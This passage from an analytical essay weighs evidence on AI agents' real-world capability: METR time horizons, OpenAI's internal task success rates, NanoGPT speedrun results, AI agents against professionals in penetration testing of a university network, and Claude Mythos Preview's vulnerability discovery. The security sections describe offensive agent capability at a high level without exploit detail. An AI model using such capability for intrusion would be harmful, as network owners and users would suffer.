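Part of the difference comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If an OpenAI researcher could do in one hour what takes METR's people ten, the same agent's horizon would be ten times shorter when measured in the researcher's time. At the full factor of ten, agents' other weaknesses would have to explain only about a threefold gap at OpenAI. The expert's time is still the right comparison for deciding whether an agent could replace that expert.

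The factor of 33 is also close to the factor of 20 that Lifland had allowed for. At the model's steady doubling time of 4.5 months, the difference amounts to about three months. So the finding that agents are much worse at real work would barely change a forecast that already included a large allowance for this. But it is strong evidence against reading METR's chart as a measure of which real jobs agents can do.

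### Is progress on real tasks slower?

Naam's second claim, which would matter more, is that at 80% success, the horizon inside OpenAI grew dramatically more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth.

OpenAI gives March and October success rates for two groups of longer tasks. We can estimate horizons from these rates by treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoint of each range, and drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two points.

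| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β of the curve | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon grows by only 30% in seven months, which would mean doubling every 19 months. The figures can therefore support either a growth rate close to METR's or a much slower one, depending on the success rate used.

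The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups. If October's success rate on the longest tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, and the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16 and would have doubled in under eight months. A worse result on long tasks would therefore make progress look faster. OpenAI's results for shorter tasks, which Naam could use, are a better basis for an 80% horizon.

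OpenAI's own version of the capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Together, these figures predict 1.9 doublings over seven months. The estimates from OpenAI's task data are 1.4 doublings at 50% success and 0.4 at 80%. Progress on real work seems to lag behind the index, but the lag is modest at 50% and uncertain at 80%.

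OpenAI warned that researchers may have delegated different tasks as the models improved, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rates understate progress if researchers started delegating harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, which is an advantage of an artificial test.

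The mix of delegated tasks affects the overall success rate because success varies widely by type of work. According to the same report, agents succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure between August and October. If half of the delegated tasks were communication and half were infrastructure, the overall rate would be 56%. If researchers shifted to 80% communication, it would rise to about 64%, even though the agents hadn't improved at either.

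### How can research speed up if agents usually fail?

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which seems hard to reconcile with an agent that fails most half-day tasks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors), thezvi interprets METR's report as putting progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Naam interprets OpenAI's data as putting progress far behind that timeline.

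OpenAI's success rates are for agents finishing a task alone, while the speed of research depends on people and agents together. If an agent succeeds at 35% of tasks that would take a researcher six hours, and the researcher can check each result in 15 minutes, trying the agent first saves an average of 1 hour 51 minutes per task. If checking takes two hours, the saving shrinks to six minutes. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction, so the time saved may vary as much as the success rates do.

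OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team, or 30% of its computing power. Yet most said that people had come up with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 35% success rate in October doesn't contradict that, because the definition sets no minimum success rate and allows for help from people. But for the same reason, saying that the system can do tasks that take a few days implies much less than saying so about a person.

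The evidence from Anthropic is more about growth than level, and Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it applies to tasks that are easy to measure. But the research that produced the better models was real work, so the result isn't just agents getting better at tests. It's unclear how much of the acceleration came from AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

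Reports from Anthropic employees also suggest fast growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that they reported a twelvefold productivity gain with the best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR puts little trust in such polls, but if people exaggerate by the same factor each time, the comparison may be more reliable than either figure.

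### Tasks that require judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on some of the work that automatic scoring leaves out. METR's researchers scored evaluations that models had designed, and models scored philosophical arguments.

The models did worse than people at scoring arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful. This is direct evidence that the models performed below the level of people who design evaluations for a living, who produce a useful one at least occasionally.

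The evidence on growth is more favourable. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff. If the tests had recorded only whether a design was useful, they would not have shown the year's improvement.

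These ratings can't be turned into a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Scoring each design also takes up an expert's time, and the experts' standards may change as they see better designs. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been critical of claims about AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

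### Would the people who run the project accept it?

A software project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, so their judgement is a stricter test than an automated check. METR used this test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR let six models try to beat a March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

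Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The 82 human steps had each cut training time by about 4% on average, though the later ones started from a program that was already highly optimised.

The project's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle become part of the project, but found many of them unoriginal. METR's staff were less positive about the evaluation designs. The speedrun has a clear goal and results are timed, so an idea can be worth accepting without being original. The share would probably be lower on a project where maintainers also care about whether they can understand and maintain the code.

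METR used the results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% speed-up. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, enough to pay a person for a speed-up of about 1.3%.

This measure includes the effort spent on failed attempts, which a success rate leaves out, and people on the project spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The difference between the models also suggests that agents are improving at this kind of work. But four of the six models achieved little or nothing, which leaves too few useful data points to fit a trend.

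### Ten professionals on a live network

Security tests also leave out much of the job. AISI's Zero Energy network had no defenders when the Astra models broke into it, and contestants in capture-the-flag tasks know there is a weakness to find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, from December 2025, used a large research university's computer science networks, with about 8,000 machines in use.

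The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses for at least ten hours. They gave the same job to several agents, including their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model writes instructions for other models, and a separate module checks the findings. The score for each weakness combined how hard it was to find and exploit with how much damage it could do. The table shows the best person and four of the agents.

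| Participant | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The best version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. But agents made more false reports than the professionals, eight of whom made none. Agents also struggled with programs that can only be used through a graphical interface.

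Cybench scores would not have predicted these results. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench and the simpler CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as much as CyAgent with the same model. A better scaffold helps an agent keep track of a long search across thousands of machines, which single puzzles hardly test. So a forecast based on puzzle scores can be too low as well as too high for real networks. The researchers note that criminals were already using AI successfully when the leading models solved about half of such benchmarks or less.

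The study has limitations. The participants had permission and student-level accounts, and the university's IT staff were watching for problems caused by the test. A real intruder would have to avoid being noticed. The scoring also favoured technically complex attacks, whereas professional testers usually look for easy ones first. The study compares agents with people at one time on one network, so it is evidence about the level of ability in 2025 but not about growth.

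### Finding weaknesses and using them

Epoch AI's cyber index mostly covers exploiting known weaknesses, but an attacker breaking into up-to-date software usually has to find a new one first. To judge how well Claude Mythos Preview does this, Epoch AI examined records of newly found weaknesses and reports from organisations that had used the model. It concluded that the size of the advance was unclear.

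Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to use it. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded in public databases was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

Some of this apparent jump in ability may come from spending on the search, which jumped at the same time. A company that searched ten times as much code with an older model might also have found several times as many weaknesses. To separate the two effects, someone would have to test the old and new models with the same budget on the same code. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. The claim suggests that some of the ability existed before Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw in the right piece of code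 is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

The organisations that used the model disagreed about how much it helped:

| Organisation | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Mozilla | As good as elite security researchers, but found no entirely new kinds of weakness |
| Palo Alto Networks | With other leading models, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks |
| Cloudflare | Could combine several minor weaknesses into a serious attack |
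| AWS | Better than earlier models, and helped strengthen well-tested code |
| curl | Found one minor weakness, and made four false reports |

Most of the praise came from companies that Anthropic had chosen as partners, and none of these assessments compares models on a fixed budget. The curl result is the most informative about finding weaknesses, because curl, a program for transferring data, is among the most thoroughly checked software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems at a more advanced level than those tools had.

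The model may still have been better than its predecessors. Once people and earlier models have removed most of the weaknesses in a program, even a much stronger model can find only the few that remain. In old software that nobody has checked for years, the same model might find dozens. The number of weaknesses found depends on the budget and the state of the software as well as the model, so a trend in that number can't be read as a trend in ability.

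Agents can also become more useful without finding more weaknesses. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages over earlier models in this work are fewer false reports and better judgement of which weaknesses are serious. Suppose a maintainer needs an hour to check each report. If the share of reports that are real rises from one in ten to one in two, the checking time per real weakness falls from ten hours to two. Maintainers could then deal with five times as many real weaknesses in the same time, even if a test that counts only the weaknesses found showed no progress.
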